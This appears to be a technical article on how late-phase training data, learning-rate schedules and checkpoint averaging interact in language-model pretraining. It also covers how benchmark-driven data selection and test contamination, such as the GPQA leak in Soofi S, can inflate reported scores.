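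| Learning rate | Random order | Worst to best | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 49.13 | 49.73 | +0.60 |
| Warmup-stable-decay | 50.56 | 50.34 | −0.22 |
| Constant, with averaged checkpoints | 49.94 | 50.95 | +1.01 |

The sorted run with averaging scored highest, but it beat the ordinary warmup-stable-decay run in random order by only 0.39 points, a small margin for single runs. The ARC Challenge scores in the average seem to come from only 299 questions, which gives each score a standard error of nearly 3 points. Sorting also raised both the benchmark average and the validation loss under the cosine schedule, where the clash should be worst, so the benchmark results improved while the loss got worse.

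Combining the remedies worked best. When Luo and colleagues let the learning rate fall only to about a third of its peak and also averaged checkpoints, the model trained on sorted data scored 1.64% higher than one trained on randomly ordered data with a standard decay. For data in random order, the best final rate was close to zero. A developer who tunes the schedule on shuffled data and then tries sorting would therefore use a final rate that is too low for sorted data, which may be why earlier studies found so little benefit from sorting.

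Another experiment is closer to actual mid-training, with a large body of average web text followed by a smaller, better set. Sorting all the data and averaging checkpoints raised the score from 47.49 to 48.69. Sorting only the late phase gave 47.45, which is no improvement. So at least part of the benefit came from the order of the ordinary text, which most developers don't sort.

### Averaging as a substitute for decay

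Tian and colleagues (2025) had already proposed replacing the decay with a weighted average of checkpoints, an approach known as warmup-stable-merge. A short calculation shows why the two are related. Take checkpoints $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_N$ from a run at a constant rate, and weights $w_i$ that sum to one. Their average is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\theta_i=\theta_1+\sum_{i=2}^{N}\Big(\sum_{j\ge i}w_j\Big)(\theta_i-\theta_{i-1}).$$

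The average scales each movement between checkpoints in proportion to the total weight of the checkpoints that come after it. For any decay schedule $\eta(t)$, we can make each weight proportional to the drop in the schedule between one checkpoint and the next, with $w_N$ proportional to the final rate. The total weight of the later checkpoints is then $\eta(t_i)/\eta(t_1)$, so the average scales down each movement just as the decay would have. The main difference is that the gradients come from training at the full rate.

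By this arithmetic, averaging also reduces the effect of the last data. If six checkpoints are weighted equally, the average includes only a sixth of the change between the fifth and the sixth. Changes made before the averaging window count in full, so if averaging wastes less good data than decay does, a shorter window may be part of the reason. Averaging also has a practical advantage, because a developer can compute several averages from the same saved checkpoints without training again.

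### When ordinary text improves the new skill

Developers usually replay earlier data in a late phase to protect older skills. Kotha and Liang (2026), in *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning*, found that replay can also help the model learn the new skill. They trained 150-million-parameter models on 4 billion tokens of mostly generic web text, with only 4 million distinct tokens from a target domain. They measured each improvement by its gain in data efficiency, or how many times more target data the recipe without the improvement would need to reach the same loss.

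With a warmup-stable-decay schedule and all the target data at the end, replay improved data efficiency by a factor of 1.53 for code, 1.85 for mathematics and 2.06 for instructions. Also moving some of the target data into the main phase raised the improvement to 2.49 for mathematics and 4.80 for instructions. When most of the target data was already in the main phase, replay no longer helped.

Kotha and Liang kept the length of the run fixed, so they began the late phase sooner whenever they added replay. The model therefore trained on the target data at a higher learning rate, which could by itself explain much of the gain. The learning rate decayed over the last 10% of training. The 4 million target tokens were only 0.1% of the run, so even 50 passes over them would have filled only half of the decay. Without replay, the model reached the target data when the rate was already well below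 its peak. The learning rate certainly mattered in these runs, since restricting the decay to the last 10%, instead of decaying over the whole run, improved data efficiency for mathematics by a factor of more than 28.

### One data budget under several learning rates

*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* (2026) describes more than 250 runs that vary the placement of the data and the learning rate separately. The researchers pretrained a 630-million-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of filtered web text at a constant learning rate. Each run continued from this checkpoint for 21 billion tokens, of which 10%, 25% or 47.75% came from FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages. They did the same with a 2.99-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only 8 of the 64 expert blocks in a layer. They trained this model on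 40 billion tokens and then on 4 or 10 billion more.

Within each comparison, the number of mathematics tokens stays the same. If mathematics makes up a share $\alpha$ of the $T$ steps and a share $\gamma$ of the late mix, the late mix lasts $\alpha T/\gamma$ steps. When $\alpha$ is 10%, a pure mathematics phase fills the last tenth of the continued run, and a mix with 20% mathematics fills the last half.

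The table shows the smaller model's lowest loss on held-out FineMath text and the share of mathematics in the late mix that produced that loss. In the last column, the learning rate stays at its peak after the mathematics is added and falls only towards the end.

| Mathematics budget | Constant rate | Decay over the whole continued run | Decay from the entry of mathematics | Later decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
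| 10% | 1.5420 (100%) | 1.6108 (20%) | 1.5394 (100%) | 1.5156 (100%) |
| 25% | 1.4717 (100%) | 1.5024 (40%) | 1.4475 (100%) | 1.4275 (100%) |
| 47.75% | 1.4217 (100%) | 1.4194 (70%) | 1.3826 (100%) | 1.3690 (100%) |

Earlier mixing gives the lowest loss when the learning rate decays over the whole continued run, but a pure final phase does when the rate is constant. The mixture-of-experts model showed the same reversal, including in runs that started from checkpoints at 20 and 30 billion tokens. The researchers repeated the training for six settings with different or reordered examples, and the losses varied by about 0.002 or less around their mean. With a 10% budget and full decay, the losses of the different mixes spanned 0.068, so chance is unlikely to explain the differences. With the largest budget they spanned only 0.007, so the best mix is much less certain.

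Mixing helps under full decay because it trains the model on the mathematics at higher learning rates. The rate falls linearly to 2% of its peak, averaging about 7% of the peak over the last tenth of the run and 26% over the last half. Spreading the mathematics over the last half instead of the last tenth nearly quadruples its average learning rate. Spreading it over the whole run doubled the average rate again, but the loss rose slightly, from 1.6108 to 1.6197. More updates then followed the mathematics on average, and their harm apparently outweighed the benefit of the higher rate.

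With a 10% budget, the timing of the decay mattered more than the placement of the data. A pure final phase under full decay gave a loss of 1.6790. The best mix lowered that loss by 0.068, while keeping the pure phase and delaying the decay lowered it by 0.163.

This only partly supports the suspicion about Kotha and Liang's result. They also found that replay helped in fine-tuning, where the target phase had its own learning-rate schedule, so the decay could not have begun before the target data arrived. Replay also helped in the shorter mixture-of-experts runs when decay began as mathematics entered, with a loss of 1.6343 for a half-and-half mix and 1.6486 for pure mathematics. The pure phase lasted only 238 steps, and replay doubled the number of steps at a substantial learning rate. Replay may also have reduced overfitting in Kotha and Liang's experiments, which repeated scarce target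 data, whereas the FineMath runs used each document at most once.

Replay also worked for them on a much larger model, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. They fine-tuned it on a small set of web-navigation examples and on Basque text. Adding general instruction data raised navigation accuracy by up to 4.5%, and adding general web text raised accuracy on Basque questions by 2%.

### How late the decay should start

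*Data Schedules and Learning Rate Schedules Should Be Designed Together* then fixed the data and varied only the length of the final decay. Its 19 sweeps covered both models, the different budgets, and two ways of introducing the mathematics, either at once or with a steadily rising share. In every sweep, the best decay tried covered 10% to 40% of the period from the first mathematics token to the end of training. It beat a constant learning rate, and it beat a decay that began with the mathematics by 0.009 to 0.066.

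For the smaller model, the best decay took up 40% of the period when the mathematics came in at once and 20% when its share rose gradually. For the mixture-of-experts model, the figures were 20% and 10%. A gradual rise needs a period twice as long to use the same number of mathematics tokens, so the best decay lasted about the same number of steps under both schedules. These optima are rough, because most sweeps jumped from 20% to 40% to 80% and the differences between neighbouring lengths were sometimes no larger than the noise.

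Once the decay started late enough, neither introducing the mathematics abruptly nor introducing it gradually was consistently better. An abrupt switch gave a slightly lower loss in the smaller model, while the better method varied for the mixture-of-experts model. One reason to change the data gradually in that model is that, after an abrupt switch, it sent far too many tokens to a few experts. This imbalance took about 80 steps to subside, which is a third of the mathematics phase in the shortest runs.

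None of the large-scale recipes described earlier follows this pattern. MiniCPM and Soofi S began the decay and the new mix together. Llama 3 and the OLMo models switched to their final mixes after the learning rate had fallen to a fifth of its peak or less. These models might have learned more from the same late data if the phase had started at a higher rate.

But these results may not hold for a released model. The largest network had 3 billion parameters and was trained on at most 50 billion tokens. The researchers measured loss on mathematical web pages, not whether the model solved more problems or answered differently. Seventeen of the 19 sweeps used the same pair of corpora. The other two replaced the mathematics with Python code and gave the same best decay lengths, which is encouraging, but code was the only alternative tested.

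A decay that is best for mathematics may also be too short for everything else. With the 10% budget, the best decay took 400 of the run's roughly 105,000 steps, or 0.4%. The small MiniCPM models, which the developers judged on general text, needed about 10% of the run. In the constant-rate runs, the loss on general web text rose as the late mix became purer. A developer who cares about both kinds of text would probably choose a longer decay and more replay than were best in these sweeps.

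### Why the learning rate changes the answer

The same study offers a mathematical model of the reversal. Suppose that some features of text matter for both general text and mathematics, others only for general text, and others only for mathematics. Both kinds of data train the shared features equally well, so moving the mathematics around affects the final mathematics loss only through the features specific to mathematics. Let $\gamma(t)$ be the share of mathematics at time $t$, and let

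$$R(s)=\int_s^T\eta(t)\,\gamma(t)\,dt$$

be the summed learning rate of all mathematics updates after time $s$. For one such feature with curvature $h$, starting error $x_0$ and gradient noise of variance $\nu$, the expected final loss is

$$\tfrac12\,h\,x_0^2\,e^{-2hR(0)}+\tfrac{\delta}{2}\,h\,\nu\int_0^T\eta(s)^2\,e^{-2hR(s)}\,ds,$$

where $\delta$ is the time between steps. The first term is what the model has still not learned about the feature. The second is leftover noise. Noise enters at every step, including steps on general text, but only mathematics updates can remove it from this feature.

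At a constant rate, $R(0)$ depends only on the number of mathematics tokens, so the first term is the same wherever they are placed. Putting them all at the end makes $R(s)$ as large as possible at every moment, which minimises the noise. The best schedule is therefore a pure final phase.

When the learning rate decays, moving some mathematics earlier raises $R(0)$, because the model trains on those tokens at a higher learning rate. The model learns more, but it has fewer mathematics updates left to reduce later noise. By the theorem, the exchange is worthwhile when the learning rate falls by more than 37% over the run and the share of mathematics is small enough. For a decay to 2% of the peak, as in the experiments, the limit on that share is about 62%, and all three budgets are below it.

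Under further assumptions about how the curvatures are distributed, the theorem also gives the best schedule for a long run with linear decay. This schedule starts with only general text, then mixes in a growing share of mathematics as the learning rate falls, and ends with only mathematics. A second theorem assumes a final phase of only mathematics and shows that, for a small enough budget and a long enough run, the decay should always start after that phase begins. Updates on mathematics at a high learning rate first remove the noise that built up during general pretraining, and the decay then keeps new noise from replacing it.

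The model leaves out forgetting caused by conflicts between general text and mathematics. In the model, general text harms the mathematics features only through random noise. In a real network, the two kinds of text can push the same parameter toward different values, which would make early placement less effective. The derivation also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas the experiments used AdamW. The derivation explains why the ranking can reverse, but the figures of 10% to 40% come only from the experiments.

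### Using the batch size instead

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?*, had reached a related conclusion in May 2026 by a different route. They keep the learning rate fixed and vary the batch size $b(t)$, since a larger batch reduces gradient noise much as a lower rate does. Their starting point is a functional scaling law, a formula that predicts the final loss from the whole course of a schedule. Up to constant factors, the loss above the unavoidable minimum is

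$$T^{-s}+\eta\int_0^T K(T-t)\,\frac{\sigma^2(t)}{b(t)}\,dt.$$

The first term falls as the model takes more steps, and it falls more slowly for harder tasks, which have a smaller $s$. The second term adds up the noise, where $\sigma^2(t)$ is the noise in the data at time $t$ and $K$ shrinks as that noise gets older.

In this model, good data is data with a smaller $\sigma^2$. At a constant batch size, $K$ makes recent noise the most harmful, so the cleanest data should come last. If the developer can also choose the batch sizes, the best place for the clean data depends on the task. On easier tasks, where noise is the main obstacle, the best batch schedule compensates for the position of the data, so the clean data can go anywhere. On harder tasks, training requires as many steps as possible, so the best plan keeps the batch small for most of the run, puts the clean data last, and enlarges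 the batch only near the end.

For these harder tasks, the plan resembles the late decay in the FineMath experiments. The model trains on the good data while it is still learning fast, and the noise reduction comes afterwards. But "good data" means different things in the two theories. In the October theory, mathematics teaches features that general text doesn't contain. In the scaling law, clean and noisy data teach exactly the same thing, so the law applies more naturally to better-filtered web pages than to data that teaches a new skill.

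Zhu and colleagues used the result to design a mid-training recipe that cuts the batch size when the better data arrives, keeps it low, and raises it again at the end. They tested it on a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, 2.4 billion of them active for each token, over 108 billion tokens of mid-training. Average accuracy on 14 benchmarks was 1.70 points higher than with a warmup-stable-decay schedule and 2.98 points higher than with a cosine decay. On public mathematics and code data, the recipe beat the strongest alternative by 3.27 points in a 600-million-parameter model and by 5.25 points in a model with the larger architecture.

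These are gains in benchmark accuracy, in a model five times the size of the largest one in the FineMath experiments. But the data for the 108-billion-token run is proprietary, so outsiders can only try to repeat the tests on public data. A smaller batch also means more optimizer steps for the same number of tokens, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the extra steps and how much from leaving the noise reduction until the end.

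## How is the late data chosen, and can the benchmark gains be trusted?

Experiments on where to place good data don't cover how to find it. A developer may start with dozens of candidate sources, too many to test each with a full pretraining run. The usual solution is to train a model briefly on each source, test it on benchmarks, and keep the sources that raise the scores. This takes less compute and seems to work, but it makes the final benchmark results harder to interpret, because the same benchmarks were used to choose the data.

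### Short trial runs

To test small datasets for Llama 3, Meta took an 8-billion-parameter model halfway through pretraining and lowered its learning rate linearly to zero over 40 billion tokens. The dataset being tested made up 30% of those tokens, and the default mix made up the rest. Meta considered this more efficient than running scaling experiments for every small dataset. Lowering the learning rate removes noise that could hide a modest difference between data sources, and it roughly imitates the phase in which the developer plans to use the data.

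Walsh and colleagues used much shorter runs, called microanneals, for OLMo 2. In the basic recipe, they took the pretrained 7-billion-parameter model and trained it on a small mix of a mathematics source and about the same amount of web text while decaying the learning rate. The 19 microanneals used 130 billion tokens in total, fewer than the three late runs used to produce the finished 7-billion-parameter model. The team tracked scores on MMLU and on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions.

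| Data mixed with web text | Total tokens | MMLU | 200 GSM8K questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (model before the microanneal) | | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| Small mathematics collection, 35% of the mix | 0.58B | 60.1 | 63.5 |
| Same collection, 12% of the mix | 1.72B | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Two copies of the collection | 0.80B | 60.3 | 66.0 |
| Four copies of the collection | 1.57B | 60.5 | 65.0 |
| TinyGSM with answers in code | 3.17B | 60.4 | 25.0 |
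| TinyGSM rewritten in prose | 6.40B | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| Two copies of the prose version | 12.6B | 62.1 | 70.0 |

The small collection has about 200 million tokens, some of them GSM8K training questions and variations on them, yet it raised the GSM8K score by 35 points. At the batch size of the main run, the shortest of these microanneals lasts about 140 steps. In that time, the model probably learned to use abilities it already partly had in the form the test requires, rather than learning to reason about quantities from scratch.

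The TinyGSM comparison supports the same conclusion. TinyGSM is a set of 11 million synthetic problems in the style of GSM8K, with solutions written as Python code. Walsh and colleagues kept the solutions that ran and contained only variable assignments, and added the numerical result to each line. Training on this version gave a score of 25.0, below the starting model by only seven questions. They then had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rewrite the same material as worked solutions in prose, and training on that version raised the score to 65.5.

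Format may not explain all of the 40-point difference, because the prose mix was also twice as long and the rewriting model may have added explanations of its own. But length can't explain much of it, since training on a second copy of the prose added only 4.5 points. A developer who had tried only the code version would have rejected the source.

These microanneals also have no control run on web text alone, which hardly matters for GSM8K but matters more for MMLU. When the OLMo 2 team decayed the learning rate on the original mix, GSM8K didn't improve, while MMLU rose by 2.0 points, about as much as in the best microanneal.

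### From single sources to a full mix

The OLMo 3 team added the missing control, a run on web text alone. Its standard microanneal used 5 billion tokens from the candidate source and 5 billion of web text, while the control used 10 billion tokens of web text. For mathematics alone, the team tested 25 sources in 80 microanneals and kept five of the sources.

Many sources helped some abilities and hurt others. Compared with web text alone, adding multiple-choice questions that a language model had written from Reddit threads raised MMLU from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered GSM8K from 22.4 to 21.2. A set of reasoning traces raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and the programming test HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, but lowered MMLU from 55.2 to 53.7.

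Because sources can also affect one another, the team tested promising ones together in full runs of 100 billion tokens, which it called integration tests. The average benchmark score rose from 49.7 in the first of five rounds to 53.1 in the last. By the last round, the team had also removed benchmark questions from the data, so the real improvement may be larger than 3.4 points.

One OLMo 3 trial shows how strongly format alone can affect a score. When the instruction data contained special chat markers, the model put those markers in its own answers, and its GSM8K score fell from 49.4 to zero, mainly because the scoring program could not read the answers. With the same chat layout in ordinary text, the model scored 46.0.

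Marin's developers tested sources usually considered high-quality, such as arXiv papers and Wikipedia, by replacing 30% of the ordinary pretraining data with one source at a time. According to Marin's retrospective on its 8-billion-parameter model, this lowered the loss on similar text but also lowered task scores. No source beat a control run on ordinary data until the team also added FLAN instruction data. The best mix was 70% ordinary data, 15% FLAN and 15% high-quality text, while 30% FLAN with no high-quality text did worse than the control. The developers suspect that task scores fell because papers and encyclopedias contain fewer multiple-choice questions and similar examples than the wider web does.

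Another Marin report, *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing*, compares decay runs that replaced up to 40% of the web text with other data. Some used science pages the team had selected to match the science questions in MMLU. Rewriting those pages as questions and answers raised the MMLU science score by about 2 points over the web-only control. But the control was best at predicting ordinary web text, with the lowest loss on C4, a collection of English web pages.

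Loss on held-out text, like a benchmark score, partly measures familiarity with a format, so a higher loss on ordinary text doesn't always mean that the model has lost an ability. In Marin's main run, the loss on C4 rose during the first cooldown and fell during the second, and the developers attribute both changes to how closely the training data's formatting matched C4's. At an earlier stage, longer decays had raised the loss on several text collections because their documents ended in a space and the training documents didn't.

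### What benchmarks add to the objective

Let $m$ be a candidate mix, $\theta(m)$ the parameters after training on it, and $\hat S$ the score on the benchmarks used for development. Within each trial, the optimizer minimises the next-token loss on $m$. The developer then chooses

$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\in\mathcal M}\hat S(\theta(m)),$$

where $\mathcal M$ is the set of mixes under consideration. The benchmark score appears in no loss function, but it determines which loss the final run minimises. A full account of the composite objective should therefore include the tests that chose the mix, as well as the mix and the learning-rate schedule.

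The OLMo 3 team was unusually explicit about selecting its main pretraining mix for benchmark performance. It trained many 30-million-parameter models on different mixes, fitted formulas that predict benchmark performance from the mix, and searched for the mix with the best predicted average. When the team changed the benchmarks to emphasise question answering, mathematics or code, the same procedure produced a mix that favoured the emphasised ability.

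Selecting data this way is reasonable if the developer wants a model that is good at those tasks, but it is a problem when the developer reports the same benchmarks as evidence of general ability.

### When the best score is partly luck

Repeated selection can also overfit to the questions in a test. Suppose 19 mixes are equally good, and each produces a model that would answer 65% of all such questions correctly. On a sample of 200 questions, each measured score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 19 scores will be about 6 points too high on average, and this advantage will disappear on new questions. With all 1,319 GSM8K test questions, the best score would be about 2.4 points too high on average. Real candidates are tested on the same questions, so the errors in their scores are partly shared and the effect is smaller.

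This can happen even if no test questions enter the training data. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a benchmark that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks for AI agents, treats repeated queries to one held-out set as a separate kind of leak and credits Dwork and colleagues with the analysis. The TinyGSM difference is far too big to be luck, but the microanneals can't show whether two copies of the mathematics collection, which scored 66.0, are really better than four, which scored 65.0.

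The standard protection against overfitting is to keep some benchmarks out of data selection. Walsh and colleagues looked at only 200 of GSM8K's questions when choosing data, and they classed GSM8K, AGIEval, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA as held-out benchmarks. Excluding GSM8K and DROP, which rose far more than the others, mid-training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's scores by an average of 4.6 points on the development benchmarks and 4.3 on the held-out ones. Because the two gains are similar, there is little sign that the data selection overfit the development benchmarks.

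GSM8K, however, is an odd choice for the held-out group. Hiding most of its questions prevents the team from fitting chance results on them, but the team also built training data specifically to raise this score. The result therefore can't show how well the model does on a kind of test it wasn't prepared for.

A held-out test also loses some of its value when developers reuse data from one model generation to the next. OLMo 3 reused all of OLMo 2's mathematics collection, which the OLMo 2 team had chosen with the help of GSM8K scores. OLMo 3's data would therefore have reflected that selection even if its own team had never looked at GSM8K.

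### Four kinds of overlap with a test

People often use "contamination" for any resemblance between training data and a benchmark, which includes four cases that affect a score differently.

| What the training data contain | Example | What a high score may overstate |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions, exact or paraphrased | GPQA questions in Soofi S | Performance on questions the model has not trained on |
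| A benchmark's training set | GSM8K training questions in OLMo 2 | Performance on problems from other authors |
| Synthetic data seeded from a benchmark | GSM8K training questions with changed numbers in OLMo 2 | Performance on problems with a different structure |
| Practice in the test's format | Multiple-choice questions written from Reddit threads in OLMo 3 | Knowledge or reasoning, as opposed to familiarity with the test |

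Meta and the OLMo 2 team made opposite choices about benchmark training sets. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of Llama 3's annealing data to measure how well the model handles a new task from a few examples. It tried GSM8K and MATH training questions only in a separate experiment. The OLMo 2 team included the GSM8K training set, a version of each question rewritten by another model, and 7,924 copies of questions with the numbers changed. The team hoped the altered copies would teach the model to follow the structure of a calculation and ignore irrelevant details.

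Neither practice breaks the usual rule against training on test questions. But the two models' GSM8K scores measure different things, and comparing them directly favours OLMo 2. Meta's rule covers only the second row of the table, so it doesn't prevent training on examples in a test's format, or on test questions that reached the training data through web pages. Marin's retrospective warns that many common benchmarks have leaked into public pretraining datasets and that Llama 3 is contaminated too.

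Developers usually look for leaked questions by searching for short runs of words, called n-grams, that occur in both the benchmark and the training data. The OLMo 3 team searched its late data this way and found entire validation or test sets of some benchmarks, often inserted into templates. It then ran the same 100-billion-token late phase with and without the matching documents. Scores on DROP, SQuAD and a mathematics benchmark were substantially lower without them. Scores on a set of programming problems were near zero either way. GSM8K had leaked completely, but the model scored better on it without the leaked material, apparently because that material's format didn't match the test's.

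The search removed more than 60,000 DROP training examples along with any test material, so the model's DROP score may have fallen because it lost legitimate training data, not because it had memorised answers. Many of those examples came from FLAN, and OLMo 2 had used the same subset of FLAN after a simpler n-gram filter. OLMo 2's 20-point gain on DROP during mid-training therefore probably came partly from DROP's own training examples.

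Paraphrased questions are harder to find because they may share few exact phrases with the original. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) combines exact matching with a search for near-duplicates and a comparison of meaning, and checks 1,535 training tasks against 3,251 test items. This method suits paraphrases better, but applying it to the hundreds of millions of documents in a late mix would take far more computation.

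### The GPQA questions in Soofi S

Paraphrased test questions can easily slip into annealing data, as they did with Soofi S, the German-English model of July 2026. Its annealing pool included QA-base, a dataset of about 3.3 billion tokens (0.05% of the pool) that was supposed to contain paraphrased training questions from 25 standard benchmarks in English and German.

Shortly after the release, outsiders found that the published dataset contained paraphrased questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in English and in machine-translated German. Some came from GPQA-Diamond, the subset that Droste and colleagues had used to evaluate the model. The team confirmed the finding and traced it to the software that built QA-base, which selected data named "train". GPQA has no training set, but its publishers distribute all its test questions under that default name.

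A wider audit found the same error with the TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling benchmarks. The Soofi team hadn't reported scores on these, but it disclosed the error so that others wouldn't mistake high scores on them for ability.

During annealing, the model's GPQA-Diamond score rose 11.1 points, from 32.3 to 43.4. The rise was gradual, with no jump when the contaminated data came in, so looking for jumps in the benchmark curve would not have caught the problem. The size of the gain wasn't unusual either, since the model also gained 18.3 points on HumanEval and 9.0 on the science and technology part of MMLU. No comparison run without the GPQA questions exists, so the rise could be mostly contamination or mostly real improvement.

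Droste and colleagues removed the GPQA results from their report and recalculated every model's average. They also withdrew a group of held-out tests that contained GPQA, released a corrected dataset, and documented the incident on the model's page. For future datasets, they now check each benchmark against a list of approved training sets based on its original publication, and they screen final mixes for n-gram overlap with their tests.

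The list of approved training sets addresses the cause directly. The n-gram screen is a weaker safeguard because the leaked questions were paraphrases. The remedies don't include retraining, so the released parameters still reflect the GPQA questions. The corrected dataset also still contains paraphrased training questions from other benchmarks, which the team included intentionally.

Code benchmarks are another reason to treat this model's scores with care. Soofi S beats NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same architecture, on the popular tests HumanEval (73.8 vs. 72.2) and MBPP (70.2 vs. 67.5). But on LBPP, a programming test designed with contamination in mind, Soofi S scores 31.0 and Nemotron 38.1. Contamination could explain the reversal, or LBPP's problems may suit Nemotron better. Either way, the two popular tests alone would give a misleading comparison.

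Others could find the Soofi team's mistake because the team had published the dataset. Outsiders can't check late data in this way if a developer keeps it private.

### Training on the test task

Removing every test question would still leave models with different amounts of practice. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much this matters. They tested 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023, about when developers began to report putting instruction data into pretraining. They then fitted accuracy $A$ to pretraining compute $C$:

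$$A=\alpha\max(0,\log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

Here $r$ is the accuracy from guessing, $c_e$ is the point at which models begin to beat it, and $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal compute, which was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 30 million tokens of multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 200 million tokens of mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage shrank to half a point on each benchmark, and neither remaining difference was statistically significant. The gap narrowed mostly because the older models improved much more than the newer ones.

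Two further tests make practice a likely explanation. In the first, fine-tuning only the older models gave them an advantage over their original versions much like that of the newer models, and training both versions on the task removed it. In the second, the newer models had no clear advantage on ARC Challenge and HellaSwag when the test compared the probabilities of possible answers, but they did when the same questions were rewritten as multiple choice. If the newer models had simply memorised the answers, they should have done better in the original form too.

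Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also count choosing data by its effect on benchmark scores as training on the test task. They name Llama 3 and Gemma as models that may have trained on the task in this indirect way, even without any benchmark data in the mix. They consider such training acceptable, or at least unavoidable, and recommend giving models equal practice on the task before comparing them.

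A larger follow-up supports that recommendation. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks, with and without first fine-tuning them on each benchmark's training set. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, to measure how well pairs of benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks then agreed on which of two models was better about 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

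Zhang and colleagues used models of up to 14 billion parameters and mostly multiple-choice tests, so the figures may differ for larger models and longer tasks. Their method also measures what a model can do after practice, so someone who plans to use a model as it is would still want the ordinary score.

### The case that the skills are real

Developers can reply that models, like students, learn useful things through practice. Walsh and colleagues trained OLMo 2 on 11 million tokens of plain arithmetic, such as products of two-digit numbers, and found that the model made far fewer mistakes within its reasoning steps. That should help with any problem that requires the same calculations.

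The OLMo 3 microanneals are a better test, because some of their mathematics data came from benchmarks and some from ordinary web pages. The table shows the gains from each microanneal over the model it started from.

| Source | Starting material | Gain on MATH | Gain on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 mathematics collection | Largely problems in the style of GSM8K | 10.4 | 38.2 |
| TinyMATH | MATH training problems, with 100 new ones for each | 13.2 | 13.9 |
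| CraneMath | Rewritten mathematical web pages | 18.5 | 27.4 |
| MegaMatt | Rewritten mathematical web pages | 8.0 | 13.0 |

The evidence here supports the developers' case fairly well. TinyMATH, which was derived from the MATH benchmark, raised GSM8K scores as much as MATH scores. CraneMath, which was derived from web pages, raised GSM8K scores by 27.4 points and gave the largest gain on MATH. Practice on one benchmark's problems can't explain gains this broad, although the web pages may have contained some benchmark questions.

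But targeting a benchmark does seem to shift the gains towards it. The OLMo 2 collection's gain on GSM8K, in points, was 3.7 times its gain on MATH. The ratio was about 1.5 for the two web sources and close to 1 for TinyMATH, which targeted MATH. The OLMo 2 collection did much better than CraneMath on GSM8K but worse on MATH, so the choice between them depends on which benchmark is used.

The fine-tuning results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues are also consistent with the developers' claims. The older models may have learned a real skill from those 200 million tokens of math problems, and the newer models may have learned it earlier. But the results show that a developer can add this skill to an older model with little training, so a high GSM8K score after a late phase is weak evidence that the model's pretraining was better.

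## Does the effect survive post-training and reach the model's behaviour?

Most people use a model only after post-training, which could build on the effects of the late data or erase them. In experiments by Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, fine-tuning nearly removed the newer models' advantage. But the two MiniCPM versions, one decayed with high-quality data and one without, were still almost 15 points apart on GSM8K after the same instruction tuning. That comparison is small, but it changes only the annealing data mix and tests the models after fine-tuning. Later studies are larger or more systematic but rarely isolate the annealing phase so well.

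### Which gains remain after fine-tuning

For *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions*, Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2026) pretrained models of 70 million to 1 billion parameters on 128 billion tokens of C4 web text. In five variants, they replaced part of the web text with other material from some point until the end of pretraining. They then fine-tuned every model on four small datasets: Python functions, maths problems (GSM8K), science questions (SciQ) and a thousand general instructions with answers (LIMA). The table shows how each variant changed the 1-billion-parameter model's held-out loss after fine-tuning, compared with pretraining on web text alone. Each number is an average over five fine-tuning runs, and negative numbers are improvements.

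| Late mix (share of new material) | Python | GSM8K | SciQ | LIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code (20%) | −0.286 | −0.015 | +0.015 | −0.001 |
| Mathematics (12%) | 0.000 | −0.091 | +0.018 | −0.006 |
| FLAN instructions (5%) | 0.000 | 0.000 | −0.002 | −0.001 |
| General knowledge and dialogue (20%) | 0.000 | +0.001 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Better-filtered web text (20%) | +0.001 | +0.001 | −0.001 | −0.002 |

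Code helped with code and mathematics with mathematics, and almost nothing else mattered. To predict which mixes would help, Liu and colleagues measured how close each one was to the fine-tuning data. They counted how often each token occurs in two collections of text and combined three standard measures of similarity between the counts. The proximity advantage of a late mix $M$ for a fine-tuning dataset $T$ is then

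$$PA(M\to T)=\mathrm{prox}(M,T)-\mathrm{prox}(\mathrm{C4},T).$$

In the smallest models, this number had a correlation of 0.87 with the improvement, but the correlation was weaker in larger models. Also, only two of the 20 combinations in the table improved the loss by more than 0.02, so any measure that picked out those two would look like a good predictor.

The five mixes also differed in amount and timing. Liu and colleagues introduced the code after a tenth of the run, the mathematics after a third, and the other three after two thirds, to avoid repeating data. By the stated shares, the models trained on about 23 billion tokens of code but only 2 billion of FLAN. Most of the code also came while the learning rate was much higher. Weighted by learning rate, the code tokens count for more than 40 times as much as the FLAN tokens.

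FLAN's failure is therefore weak evidence against late instruction data, which raised the benchmark scores of several base models. Fine-tuning may teach the question-and-answer format anyway, in which case a model that learned it earlier gains nothing lasting. The results of Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues would fit that explanation.

### Less to learn, less to forget

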